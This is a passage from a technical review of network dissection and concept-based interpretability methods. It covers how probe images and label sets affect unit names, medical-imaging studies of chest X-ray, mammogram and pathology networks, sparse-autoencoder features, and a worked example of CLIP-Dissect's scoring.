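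No one needs to leave everyday photographs to see how much the probe images matter. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used network dissection to name 123 units of a ResNet-18 scene network twice. They used the 19,733 images of ADE20K the first time and the 10,103 images of Pascal the second. Both collections are part of Broden, yet 60 of the units received very different names. These six units illustrate the range:

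| Unit | Name from ADE20K | IoU | Name from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 318 | computer | 0.079 | tv | 0.251 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | tv | 0.086 |

Unit 386 kept nearly the same name, but its score tripled. Unit 257 barely qualified as a tent detector on ADE20K but was a strong bus detector on Pascal. Some of these units could be polysemantic, responding to both tents and buses, for example. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered this, but found that a unit's score for the name from the other collection was usually below 0.04.

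They suspect that the collections differ too much in what their images show. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's. Because of the size limit, such a difference would affect the scores. If a dog fills a tenth of each image it appears in, dogs cover 1.2% of the pixels in Pascal and 0.05% in ADE20K. A perfect dog unit could then score up to 0.42 for dogs on Pascal but only 0.10 on ADE20K, where its score for some other concept might easily be higher.

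The two collections also have different lists of labels, which could account for some of the new names. But the choice of photographs matters even when the concepts are the same. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues used a method called TCAV to find a direction in the network's responses that separates images with the concept from images without it. The directions from ADE20K and Pascal worked reasonably well on their own collections, but the average cosine similarity between them was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions.

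Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe images that resemble the network's training images. They tested network dissection on a single scene network, using two collections of everyday photographs. Mammograms differ from everyday photographs much more than these collections differ from each other, so the effect could well be larger, but they didn't test this.

Their advice is hard to follow in medicine. Mammograms are easy to use as probe images, but someone must also outline the findings in them before units can be scored automatically. Lu and Perer note that medical collections with such dense labels are generally unavailable. Lu and Perer's system instead lets a radiologist inspect a unit's top-activating images and add a missing concept by hand.

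### Concepts without an outline

Some medical concepts have no region to outline. Breast density describes the breast as a whole. A radiologist identifies an asymmetry by comparing two views, and needs an earlier image to see a change since the last scan. If a network takes one image at a time, no unit in it can respond to the difference between two scans, so the absence of such a unit is not evidence against the labels. For a network that takes several images together, the label would have to apply to the whole set.

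A density label could cover the entire image, as Broden's scene labels do. But Broden has 468 scenes, each with few images, whereas BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for reporting breast images, has only four density categories. If 40% of the mammograms belong to one category, its label covers 40% of the pixels and the IoU cannot exceed 0.0125. A score that compares responses image by image would suit such concepts better.

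Faces raise the same difficulty. In *Interpreting Face Inference Models using Hierarchical Network Dissection*, Teotia, Lapedriza and Ostadabbas (2021) considered Broden's concepts "barely relevant" to faces, so they built a Face Dictionary for their method instead. It has 38 local concepts, such as "pointy nose" or the movement of a particular facial muscle, and 12 global ones for apparent age, gender, ethnicity and skin tone.

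For the global concepts, the method ignores where a unit fires. It takes the unit's highest activation $m_n$ on each image $n$ and ranks the images by this value, with rank $R_n = 1$ for the lowest. Each group $s$, such as women or men, then receives a score averaged over its $N_s$ images, which the method converts into a relative probability:

$$
C_s = \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{n \in s} R_n\, m_n, \qquad P_s = \frac{C_s}{\sum_t C_t}
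$$

Suppose two images of men produce activations of 1 and 2, and two images of women produce 3 and 4. The score is (1×1 + 2×2)/2 = 2.5 for men and (3×3 + 4×4)/2 = 12.5 for women, so the probability for women is 12.5/15, or 0.83. The unit counts as leaning towards women because 0.83 exceeds the threshold of 0.55. For age and ethnicity, which have four groups each, the threshold is 0.30.

Local concepts need another correction, because several can occupy the same part of a face. One unit in a gender classifier had an IoU of 0.19 with "5 o'clock shadow" and 0.11 with "rosy cheeks". Both labels mark the cheeks, so good overlap with either mostly shows that the unit fires on cheeks. Teotia and colleagues therefore use IoU to find the region of the face, then compare the concepts in that region by combining each concept's IoU with the strength of the unit's responses. On this measure, "rosy cheeks"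 scored 0.23 and "5 o'clock shadow" scored 0.19.

Teotia and colleagues dissected six face networks for tasks such as estimating age and recognising smiles. In most of them, their method matched roughly 70–80% of the units in the deeper layers with a concept, compared with 50–60% for ordinary network dissection. Both methods used the Face Dictionary, so this difference isn't evidence against Broden. The researchers concede that the comparison isn't strictly fair, because ordinary network dissection cannot detect global concepts. Their thresholds for global concepts are also lenient, at only 0.05 above an even split, so some of the extra units may have only a slight preference for their matched concept.

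Both methods found many units for the cheeks and very few for the nose, as one would expect from the size limit. Teotia and colleagues link this difference to the larger area of the cheek concepts.

A more convincing test of the dictionary used networks with a known bias. Teotia and colleagues trained gender classifiers on sets in which x% of the men and (100 − x)% of the women wore glasses. When all the men and none of the women wore glasses, the network had more than three times as many eyeglasses units as when both groups wore them equally often. Networks with intermediate bias had about as many eyeglasses units as the balanced one, although their total number of eye-region units grew with the bias. The dictionary could therefore detect the feature that the biased data encouraged the network to use, but the number of eyeglasses units reflected only the most extreme bias.

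Broden's labels suit sound networks even less well, since a recording has no objects to outline. *AND* (2024), short for Audio Network Dissection, describes existing tools for vision and language networks as incompatible with acoustic networks. It uses a large language model to help describe the sounds each unit responds to. One of its tests examines the last layer of a classifier, where names are easy to check because the units normally correspond to known classes. This helps to validate the naming method but doesn't show how understandable the earlier units are.

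### Everyday labels can suit a specialised network

A narrow training task doesn't by itself make Broden-style labels unsuitable. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, Khosla and Wehbe (2026) trained a separate network to predict activity in each of four brain regions, starting from random weights and without category labels. The training data came from four volunteers who looked at about 37,000 everyday photographs while a scanner recorded activity in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Khosla and Wehbe then treated each voxel's predicted response as a unit and dissected it with labelled photographs of everyday scenes.

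For three of the regions, the concept with the highest median IoU agreed with what neuroscientists already believed: "head" for the face area, "signboard" for the area linked to written words and "person" for the body area. In the fourth region, linked to places, many units matched "window". The median IoU for "head" in the face area was 0.125 and some units reached 0.20, while the best head unit in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet reached 0.15. These values are not directly comparable with those of Bau and colleagues, because Khosla and Wehbe computed an IoU for each image and averaged the results.

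A separate experiment, in which the volunteers viewed faces, bodies, words and other categories, supports the names. In the word and body areas, the voxels whose units best matched "head" also tended to respond most selectively to real faces, with correlations of about 0.6–0.7. The names probably worked well because the training photographs, probe images and labels all covered the same everyday subjects.

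The labels did not include "face", so units that responded to faces were labelled "head". Khosla and Wehbe also retrained the face-area network without any photographs of people. The median IoU for "head" fell from about 0.13 to 0.08, but 1,935 units still matched the label, down from 2,192. Images generated to excite these units contained concentric circles. "Head" therefore describes where the units fire in ordinary photographs, but they may detect a more general pattern.

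When Khosla and Wehbe trained one network on 28,910 voxels from across the ventral visual cortex, the matches were mostly with heads, signboards, skin and food. They take the lack of units for other concepts as evidence that this part of the brain isn't selective for those concepts, but acknowledge that the range of photographs, the precision of the labels and the resolution of the scanner may have limited the result. The argument is also weaker for categories missing from the list of labels, because a unit for such a category would either go unmatched or be labelled as something similar.

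### When better labels may not help

A low score can also be correct, and Freiesleben interprets the many unmatched units this way. Missing labels can't explain the 62 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people failed to describe even in their own words. These people were not experts, but expertise should make little difference for the everyday photographs they were looking at. Such units may be polysemantic, carry only part of a concept, or respond to a pattern that no one would recognise as one thing.

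Labels made for a specialised domain may not match what a network has learned either. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the responses of an ImageNet network to test how easily it could recognise concepts. They scored the classifiers by normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images that show the concept above those that don't, adjusted for how common the concept is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes those concepts are meant to explain. The gap was wider for a collection of bird photographs with its own specialised labels, where the concepts scored 2.3% and the species 65.9%.

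A network that can recognise a bird more easily than the features people use to describe it may not rely on those features. A mammogram network could likewise separate suspicious from benign images without a unit for each finding that radiologists name. Its units would then match medical labels poorly because of a real difference between the network and radiologists.

More labels can also produce matches that mean little. Khosla and Wehbe found that networks with random weights had units that matched sky, grass and road, probably because of simple cues such as colour. A long list is also harder for people to use. In an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues with 125 online workers, participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when the explanation used eight concepts, but 57% when it used 32. Those explanations combined many concepts to account for one prediction, so the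 result is a weaker objection to a long list when each unit receives only one label from it.

Dissecting the same medical network with both Broden and medical labels would be the most direct way to measure how far Broden underrates it. Lu and Perer did not do this for their mammogram network, and Teotia and colleagues did not score their face networks against Broden. Their studies give good reasons to use specialised labels but don't estimate how many units Broden would miss. The comparison should include an untrained copy of the network, because medical labels might raise that copy's scores too.

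## What medical labels and radiologists found in medical networks

Several teams have examined medical networks using medical labels or expert readers instead of Broden, and all of them found units that match something a clinician would recognise. Between 2018 and 2022, some teams kept network dissection's IoU but changed the labels, while others showed radiologists the images that activated a unit and asked what they saw. The studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly score sparse-autoencoder features, often using a language model to both name and judge them.

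### Disease labels in place of Broden

Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, dissected chest X-ray networks that all used the DenseNet-121 design. They took their labels from two collections of X-rays. One marks eight diseases with rectangular boxes, and the other outlines diseased areas, parts of the lungs and medical apparatus. The team counts 14 distinct concepts.

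They kept the 0.5% activation threshold and the 0.04 cutoff, but summed each IoU only over images that contain the concept. Firing on healthy patients therefore does not lower a unit's IoU, and a unit that fires at the base of the lungs in every X-ray could count as a detector for a disease that usually appears there.

The clearest comparison is between two networks trained on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays with labels for common findings. One used an ordinary loss. The other weighted each positive label by the ratio of negative to positive labels in the batch. If 2 X-rays in a batch show pneumonia and 30 don't, an error on one of the 2 counts 15 times as much as an error on one of the 30. The weighted network had 100 detectors, compared with 65 in the ordinary one. It had three times as many detectors for consolidation, in which fluid or other material replaces the air in part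 of the lung.

However, the weighted network was no better at diagnosis as measured by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with a finding above a random one without it. Two networks can therefore diagnose equally well even if their numbers of detectors differ by half. Random rotations of AlexNet gave a similar result for everyday photographs.

Khakzar and colleagues also asked whether disease detectors appear when the training labels don't name any diseases. They trained networks on BrixIA, a set of COVID-19 X-rays in which each of six lung regions has a severity score from 0 to 3. Some networks predicted all six scores and others only a single total from 0 to 18. The networks that predicted six scores had more detectors. Pretraining on CheXpert greatly increased the number of detectors, especially for networks that predicted only the total.

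But CheXpert's labels name diseases, so the networks pretrained on it had not learned from severity alone. Better evidence comes from a network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the six scores. It had more detectors during training than at the start. Across this network and its CheXpert-pretrained counterpart, units for consolidation and ground-glass opacity (a hazy area in the lung) became more common, while units for the left lung became rarer. Networks with neither CheXpert pretraining nor regional scores struggled to learn separate concepts.

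Another pair of networks learned only to separate healthy from unhealthy X-rays. The one trained with an ordinary loss had few detectors, mostly for an enlarged heart or a change in the outline of the heart and central chest. The one trained with a weighted loss also had many detectors for consolidation, pneumonia and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), though still fewer than the networks trained on disease labels. This fits the earlier finding that scene networks develop units for whatever helps with the task, even if it isn't labelled.

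With only 14 concepts, dissection can show that one training method produces more pneumonia-like units than another, but it gives much weaker evidence of what any single unit detects. A unit that responds to every white patch in the lungs would overlap with the labels for consolidation, infiltration and pneumonia, and the method would give it whichever label scored highest. The boxes also include healthy tissue around the disease. Units that detect anything outside the 14 concepts go unmatched, just as medical units would with Broden.

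Two controls would have helped. One is to test a network with random weights, since the networks in the before-and-after comparison started from pretrained weights. The other is to place each patient's boxes on another patient's X-ray. If a unit scored almost as well with the wrong boxes, its score would mainly reflect where the disease usually appears.

Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2019), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, had earlier applied dissection to three networks that outline tumours in brain scans. One unit matched the whole tumour, another seemed to follow the swelling around it, and a third followed the brain's white and grey matter. The networks learned from tumour outlines, so a unit that matches the tumour is close to what they were trained to produce. The white and grey matter unit is more surprising because the training labels did not include those tissues,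 but the team had no outlines of them to compare it with and recognised the match by eye.

Natekar and colleagues also adjusted the method in ways that favour a match. They chose a threshold of 1% because it gave the best results, then removed isolated specks from each mask and kept only the largest connected region inside the brain. If a unit fired on the tumour and on scattered spots elsewhere, this cleanup would delete many of the spots before scoring. They present selected units and don't estimate how common such units are.

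### Linking a named unit to a diagnosis

These scores measure concept match, so they can't tell us whether the network uses a consolidation unit when it judges an X-ray. Khakzar and colleagues proposed semantic attribution to connect the two. For each value $a_k^i$ in the activation map of unit $k$, they estimate its contribution to the output $f$ with a method called integrated gradients:

$$
s_k^i = a_k^i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha a_k^i)}{\partial a_k^i}\, d\alpha
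$$

The integral is the average slope of the output as the value rises from zero to its actual size. If the value is 4 and the average slope is 0.5, the contribution is 2. The unit's total contribution is the sum of the absolute values of these contributions, $\sum_i |s_k^i|$. The researcher then finds the unit with the largest total and looks up its label.

In the severe COVID-19 cases the team presents, the top unit was a consolidation detector, which makes clinical sense. But a unit's total contribution measures how active it is more than whether it raises or lowers the predicted severity. If one part of the map raises the prediction by 2 and another lowers it by 2, the unit's contribution is 4, although its net effect is zero. The method also estimates the unit's role from slopes, and the team did not switch the unit off to see whether the predicted severity fell.

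### What experts saw in mammogram networks

Asking experts what units detect requires neither outlines nor a fixed list of concepts. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned four ImageNet networks (AlexNet, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152) to decide whether a patch of a mammogram contained cancer, with AUCs from 0.86 to 0.89. Two breast radiologists and a medical physicist, all co-authors, then examined the patches that most strongly activated selected units. For each unit, they said whether they recognised a phenomenon and, if so, described it and how it relates to breast cancer.

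The team compared the descriptions of 134 units with the BI-RADS vocabulary. Many units responded to findings in this vocabulary, such as calcifications, masses with spiculated (star-shaped) edges, dense tissue and architectural distortion (disturbance of the normal tissue pattern). The training labels had indicated only whether cancer was present. Other units seemed unrelated to cancer, and some responded to both masses and calcifications.

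One unit in VGG-16 responded to the pectoral muscle, for which the team listed no BI-RADS category. Any radiologist would recognise the muscle, so a list limited to cancer findings can underrate how interpretable a mammogram network is, much as Broden does. Medical labels also need to cover normal anatomy, and probably markers and other objects that appear in the images.

The comparison was qualitative, and Wu and colleagues don't report what share of the 134 units matched a BI-RADS term. The follow-up study, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMiner*, gives a number. Its network was a ResNet-152 that classified patches as normal, benign or malignant. The last convolutional layer had 2,048 units, too many for experts to review, so the team ranked them by influence:

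$$
\text{influence of a unit on a class} = \text{highest activation in the image} \times \text{weight for that class}
$$

A radiologist and a medical physicist examined 60 units, the 20 that were most often influential for each of three classes. At least one expert named a medical phenomenon for 45 of the 60. The names they gave were often specific, such as "benign vascular calcifications" or "edge of a mass with circumscribed margins".

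DeepMiner then used these names to explain individual predictions by listing the named units among the eight most influential. In one case, the network wrongly classified a benign mass as malignant, even though the experts had associated its most influential unit with calcified blood vessels, a benign finding. Such an explanation could alert a radiologist to a doubtful prediction, but the study did not test this.

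### Why 45 out of 60 is not a rate for the layer

The experts found a recognisable meaning in 45 of the 60 units they saw, but those 60 were only 3% of the layer's 2,048 units. The true share for the layer could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the other 1,988 units had a recognisable meaning, to 99%, if all of them did. A random sample of 60 could have narrowed this range, but the team chose units for their influence. The earlier mammogram study has a similar problem, because it selected some units at random and others because their strongest patches mostly contained cancer.

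The result could still describe the units that matter most to the network's decisions. The 60 units filled 59% of the top-eight places for normal tissue, 70% for benign findings and 76% for malignant ones. However, the measure of influence uses the highest activation, while the network averages each activation map before applying the weight. In a map with 49 positions, a unit with a value of 49 at one position and zero elsewhere has a maximum of 49 and an average of 1. A unit with a value of 10 everywhere has a maximum and an average of 10. With equal weights, the first unit scores almost five times as high on the measure, although it contributes only a tenth as much.

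Counting a unit if either expert names it also makes the figure generous. If each expert named half the units, and their choices were unrelated, at least one of them would name

$$
1 - (1 - 0.5)^2 = 0.75
$$

of the units, which is exactly 45 out of 60. The result is therefore compatible with two experts who agree no more often than chance would produce. How often both named the same unit, and whether they gave it the same name, would be more informative.

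The experts also named each unit after seeing its strongest patches, and no one asked them to use the name to predict which new patches would make the unit fire. People can see a theme in a unit's top images that the unit doesn't reliably detect, as with the random mixture of AlexNet units whose top images all seemed to show heads. Selecting units that are influential for the malignant class makes a theme more likely, because these units tend to fire on malignant patches, many of which presumably contain masses. An expert who writes "mass" may be describing the patches correctly even if the unit responds to something else in them.

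Controls would show how much this matters. The experts could have judged a mix of real units and controls, either units from an untrained network or random sets of patches, without knowing which were which. If they had named 40 out of 60 controls, the 45 would be very weak evidence that the real units are interpretable.

The comparison with radiologists' written reports needs a similar control. DeepMiner measured how close the words in a unit's name were to the words in the report, using a model that places words with similar meanings near each other. The average similarity was 0.627 for the most influential unit and 0.533 for the top eight. But mammogram reports share much of their vocabulary, so a unit's name may also resemble another patient's report. It is hard to know whether 0.627 is high without also measuring the similarity to other patients' reports.

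### Systems that let clinicians name or remove units

Lu and Perer objected that DeepMiner makes radiologists label a network's units before they can use it. In their own system, radiologists label units while reading mammograms. The radiologist draws around a suspicious area, and the program highlights every unit whose mask overlaps the drawn area with an IoU above 0.2. The radiologist can then look at the images that activate those units most strongly and name the units as a group. For a new image, the system shows how strongly the units with each name respond and how well their masks fit the drawn area.

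Here the IoU is used only to find candidates, not to decide the final label, and it suits that role well. Two units may overlap with the same drawing even though one detects calcifications and the other detects dense tissue nearby, and their other images should reveal the difference. Lu and Perer acknowledge that the system hasn't been extensively evaluated, so it remains a proposal for collecting names and not evidence that the names fit the units.

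In *From explanation to intervention*, Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) gave clinicians more control over a chest X-ray network. Their program turns each unit into a statement that is true for an image if the unit's overall response is above its average over the training images. A decision tree then learns to reproduce the network's answers from these statements. Clinicians examine where the units fire, attach meanings to them and remove any that make no clinical sense. The team could remove such units without harming performance.

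Removing the units that clinicians rejected changes the set of rules that imitates the network, so it shows only that the rules work without those units. The original network may still rely on them, and the remaining units may carry the same information. Ngan and colleagues also doubt that anyone can list every relevant radiological concept in advance, which supports letting experts supply names as they go.

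### Sparse-autoencoder features against clinical labels

Researchers began applying sparse autoencoders to medical image models in 2024. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) trained one on Mammo-CLIP, an image-text model for mammograms and their reports. The autoencoder produced 16,384 features from the 2,048 units of Mammo-CLIP's last layer. For each of two findings, masses and suspicious calcifications, Nakka selected the ten features with the highest average activation on images that contained the finding. Nakka's program then drew boxes around the strongest 5% of each feature's responses and compared them with boxes that mark the finding.

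The score is mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the rectangles are correct and when they match more of the marked boxes. A rectangle counted as correct if its IoU with a marked box was at least 0.25.

| Finding | Version of Mammo-CLIP | Best of the ten features | Average of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious calcification | fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.107 |
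| Suspicious calcification | pretrained only | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| Mass | fine-tuned | 0.316 | 0.168 |
| Mass | pretrained only | 0.053 | 0.028 |

Even the best features located the findings only roughly, and three of the ten mass features in the fine-tuned network scored zero. Scores were much higher after fine-tuning, although neither version of the network was trained on the boxes. Part of that gain may have come from using an autoencoder that didn't suit the pretrained network, since Nakka trained it on the fine-tuned calcification network and reused it for the others.

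The study also shows that a few example images can mislead. Nakka judged from heatmaps of such images that seven of the ten calcification features fired strongly in the marked area, while the mass features aligned poorly with it. Over the whole dataset, however, the mass features aligned better on average than the calcification features.

Keeping only about ten of the top features for each class was often enough to restore nearly all of the network's AUC, and switching off more than ten made it drop sharply. This suggests that a small group of features has a causal role, but not that their clinical meaning explains it. Ranking features by average activation favours those that are active everywhere. One of the top calcification features, number 15,699, fired on the background whether or not calcifications were present. Removing the most active features might damage any network, and Nakka did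 not test whether removing equally active features of another kind would have the same effect.

Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, studied MedCLIP, an image-text model for chest X-rays. They measured how strongly each feature's activation correlated with each of CheXpert's findings. To see whether a feature favoured one finding, they converted the absolute correlations $|\rho_{i,j}|$ into shares that add up to 1 and calculated their entropy:

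$$
p_{i,j} = \frac{|\rho_{i,j}|}{\sum_k |\rho_{i,k}|}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{i,j}\log_2 p_{i,j}
$$

An entropy of 0 means that a feature correlates with only one finding, and 3.81 means that it correlates equally with all 14. The average was 2.25 for the sparse-autoencoder features and 2.38 for MedCLIP's own units. These averages are equivalent to correlating equally with about 4.8 and 5.2 findings, so the improvement is small.

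The entropy also doesn't measure how strong the correlations are. A feature that correlates at 0.02 with fractures and not at all with anything else gets a perfect score of 0. One that correlates at 0.6 with both fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart, which often occur together, gets a worse score of 1.

In another test, Renzulli and colleagues used MedGemma, a medical model that processes images and text, to name each feature from the images that activated it most strongly. MedGemma then used the name to pick out the activating images from a set in which half did not activate the feature. After removing duplicates, the team found 21 features with an accuracy above 70%, including "right-sided pleural effusion with possible loculations" (fluid around the right lung, possibly in separate pockets). Only two of MedCLIP's own units exceeded 70%. But the autoencoder had 8,192 features and MedCLIP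 had 512 units. If the team scored all of them, 0.26% of the features and 0.39% of the units passed that threshold.

Overall, accuracy was higher for the features, and it fell when the team assigned the names to the wrong features. This control shows that the names carry some information about the features, but not whether a radiologist would accept them. The team says that validation by medical experts is still necessary.

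Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used better controls on a much larger collection of 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. They compared a biomedical model, BiomedParse, with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, and with a copy of BiomedParse that had random weights. Each feature's score depends on the organs visible in its ten top-activating images:

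$$
M = C \times S, \qquad S = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 121}
$$

*C* is the average overlap between the sets of organs in each pair of images, and *H* is the entropy of the organ counts over 121 possible organs. If all ten images show only the liver, both *C* and *S* are 1, so the score is 1. If all ten show the same eleven organs, *C* is still 1, but *H* is log 11 and *S* falls to 0.5. A feature that perfectly detects one level of the abdomen would therefore score half as much as a feature that detects slices with a single organ.

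The team tried 32 autoencoder settings for each model and, for each setting, averaged the scores of the ten best features. Scores ranged from 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3, from 0.036 to 0.394 for BiomedParse and from 0.038 to 0.202 for the random network. Every DINOv3 setting beat the random network, but some BiomedParse settings did not. Because the random network also scored above zero, a positive score doesn't require any learned knowledge of anatomy. DINOv3, a general model, generally scored higher than BiomedParse, so a network trained on medical images won't necessarily have the clearest medical features.

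For the 100 highest-scoring features of each trained model, MedGemma wrote a description from five images. In a separate run, it was given the same five images and chose between that description and four from other features. It chose correctly for 83 DINOv3 features and 70 BiomedParse features, where guessing would give about 20. This is an easy test, because the other descriptions were picked at random and might describe a different body part or type of scan. The test also reuses the images the description was based on, so it checks whether the description fits those images, not whether it predicts the feature's response to new ones. The scans showed only normal anatomy. Wesp and colleagues name expert evaluation as a key next step.

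### Scoring nearly every feature

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a model that writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report from the images and accompanying text. Most of the figures above describe the best features a team could find, but this team collected enough examples to name and score 99.5% of its autoencoder's 16,384 features.

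GPT-4o, a general language model, wrote a description of each feature from 50 examples. A language model then used the description to predict whether the feature was active in up to 200 others, half of them positive where possible. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of active examples that receive a "yes"):

$$
F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}
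$$

Only 288 features, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5. Bouzid and colleagues treat 0.5 as random performance, which is right for a judge that flips a coin, but a judge that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1). Recall was consistently higher than precision, so the judge leaned towards "yes". Scores between 0.5 and 0.67 are therefore weak evidence that a description is good.

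The best descriptions included chest tube placement or removal (0.96) and aortic tortuosity or calcification (0.89). Another feature (0.93) responded to the word "however" in clinical findings. It is easy to understand, but it concerns how radiologists write, not what an X-ray shows. Some of the successful features were more specific than CheXpert's findings, so even this standard set of medical labels would have missed part of what they detect.

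A low score is harder to interpret because the language models were given only text. The team did not trust GPT-4o to read X-rays. If a feature responded to something visible that no report mentioned, the models could not describe it. The 1.8% is therefore the share that this method could describe well, and a method that used the images might find more.

Bouzid and colleagues also tested whether features affect the model's output by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's internal responses while it writes. Steering with a feature for pleural effusions sometimes added an effusion to a report that had ruled one out. But a language model that compared the reports found unrelated changes more often than intended ones. The most successful feature produced the intended change and no others in 11.3% of reports, and about 35% of all attempts had no visible effect. A feature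 can therefore have a reliable name without giving precise control over the output.

### Expert judgement and names set by training

Recent studies have rarely asked clinicians to judge features directly. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) did, but for a system that searches medical text. Five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features and judged whether each would activate on a given passage. Their combined answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages, with an AUC of 0.92. This test measures predictability, and it avoids the hindsight in the mammogram studies because the experts had to apply a description someone else had written. However, the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result doesn't apply to a typical feature.

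*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) used pathologists' labels differently, to train the features themselves. Gleason grading classifies prostate cancer by the arrangement of its glands, using patterns numbered 3 to 5. The team first trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on biopsy images, then continued training it on 812 tissue samples in which three pathologists had outlined forms such as cribriform glands, which look like sieves. The features had to predict what share of the pathologists had marked each small area, and a penalty limited how many features could be used to predict each form. This process produced 69 named features.

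These names partly result from training, because the features changed to fit the labels. A good match on the same samples would be weak evidence of what the network had learned by itself. Results from other hospitals and other readers are better evidence. The cribriform features detected cribriform glands in biopsies from an external hospital with an AUC of 0.849, without further training. For pattern 5, the AUC ranged from 0.846 to 0.919 on tissue samples the team had not used in training, measured against the labels of up to six pathologists.

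The team then removed each pattern's named features before they reached the grading network, and predictions of that pattern fell by 49% to 98%. To check whether removing any active features would have the same effect, they also removed 20 random sets of unnamed features with the same size and activity. The named set had the largest effect for every pattern. For any one pattern, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21. The mammogram study lacked this control, so this result is much stronger evidence that the named features have a causal role.

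Both results concern groups of features. The map for cribriform glands adds up 24 features, and the set for pattern 4 contains 34. Some features belong to several forms. Most of those for comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside the tumour's glands) are also used for cords of tumour cells. A group can match a pathologist's concept and affect the grade even if none of its features would do so alone.

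## Naming units with image-text and language models

Outlining findings and reviewing units one at a time both take radiologists' time. An image-text model could replace much of this work, because it can estimate how well a word fits an unlabelled image. Researchers can then compare a unit with any list of words, including medical terms. But the accuracy of the unit names depends on the model's ability to recognise what the words describe, which is hard to assume for medical images.

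### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a name

The best-known image-text model is OpenAI's CLIP. It has an image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which does the same for a word or phrase. OpenAI trained the two together on a very large number of captioned images, so that an image and its caption produce similar lists. The inner product of an image's list and a text's list measures how well the text fits the image.

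Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use these similarities in place of pixel labels. The probe images need no annotation, and any text can serve as the concept set. In most experiments, Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words. The method has three steps:

1. CLIP calculates the similarity between every probe image and every concept. This gives a matrix $P$ with one row per image and one column per concept.
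2. The network under study processes the same images, and the researcher averages each unit's activation map to get one number per image.
3. The program scores each concept by how well it fits the images that activate the unit most strongly, and the concept with the highest score becomes the unit's name.

The score is called soft weighted pointwise mutual information. To calculate it, the program first turns each row of $P$ into probabilities that add up to 1 across the concepts:

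$$
p(t_m \mid x_i) = \frac{e^{10P_{i,m}}}{\sum_j e^{10P_{i,j}}}
$$

It then scores concept $t$ for unit $k$:

$$
\text{score}(t,k) = \sum_i \log\bigl(1 + w_i\,(p(t \mid x_i) - 1)\bigr) - \log p(t)
$$

The weight $w_i$ is 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most strongly, falls steadily to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. The sum is roughly the logarithm of the probability that the concept fits all of the unit's top images. The last term, $p(t)$, is the average of that probability over all units in the layer. Subtracting its logarithm penalises words that would fit any unit's images.

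Suppose there are four mammograms, three concepts and a layer with two units. The table shows invented similarities, with the resulting probabilities in brackets, and each unit's average activation.

| Mammogram | "calcification" | "mass" | "breast" | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with calcifications | 0.30 (0.424) | 0.10 (0.057) | 0.32 (0.518) | 9 | 2 |
| 2, with calcifications | 0.28 (0.371) | 0.12 (0.075) | 0.32 (0.554) | 7 | 1 |
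| 3, with a mass | 0.10 (0.057) | 0.30 (0.424) | 0.32 (0.518) | 2 | 8 |
| 4, with no findings | 0.10 (0.091) | 0.10 (0.091) | 0.32 (0.819) | 1 | 5 |

To keep the arithmetic short, give each unit's top two images a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. For unit A, the probability that "breast" fits both top images is 0.518 × 0.554 = 0.287. For "calcification" it is only 0.424 × 0.371 = 0.157. But "breast" also fits unit B's top images, so its average over the two units is 0.356, while the average for "calcification" is 0.081. Unit A's scores are therefore

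$$
\log\frac{0.157}{0.081} \approx 0.7 \;\text{ for "calcification"}, \qquad \log\frac{0.287}{0.356} \approx -0.2 \;\text{ for "breast"}
$$

"Mass" scores about −1.6 for unit A, so the method names the unit "calcification". It names unit B "mass", although one of that unit's top two images shows no mass. The method always returns the highest-scoring name on the list, even if that name describes the unit poorly.

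The score is "soft" because the real weights are slightly below 1. If a weight were exactly 1, a concept with zero probability on that top image would score minus infinity. At a weight of 0.998, the image instead contributes log 0.002, or about −6.2, which a good fit on the other images can offset.

### How good the names are

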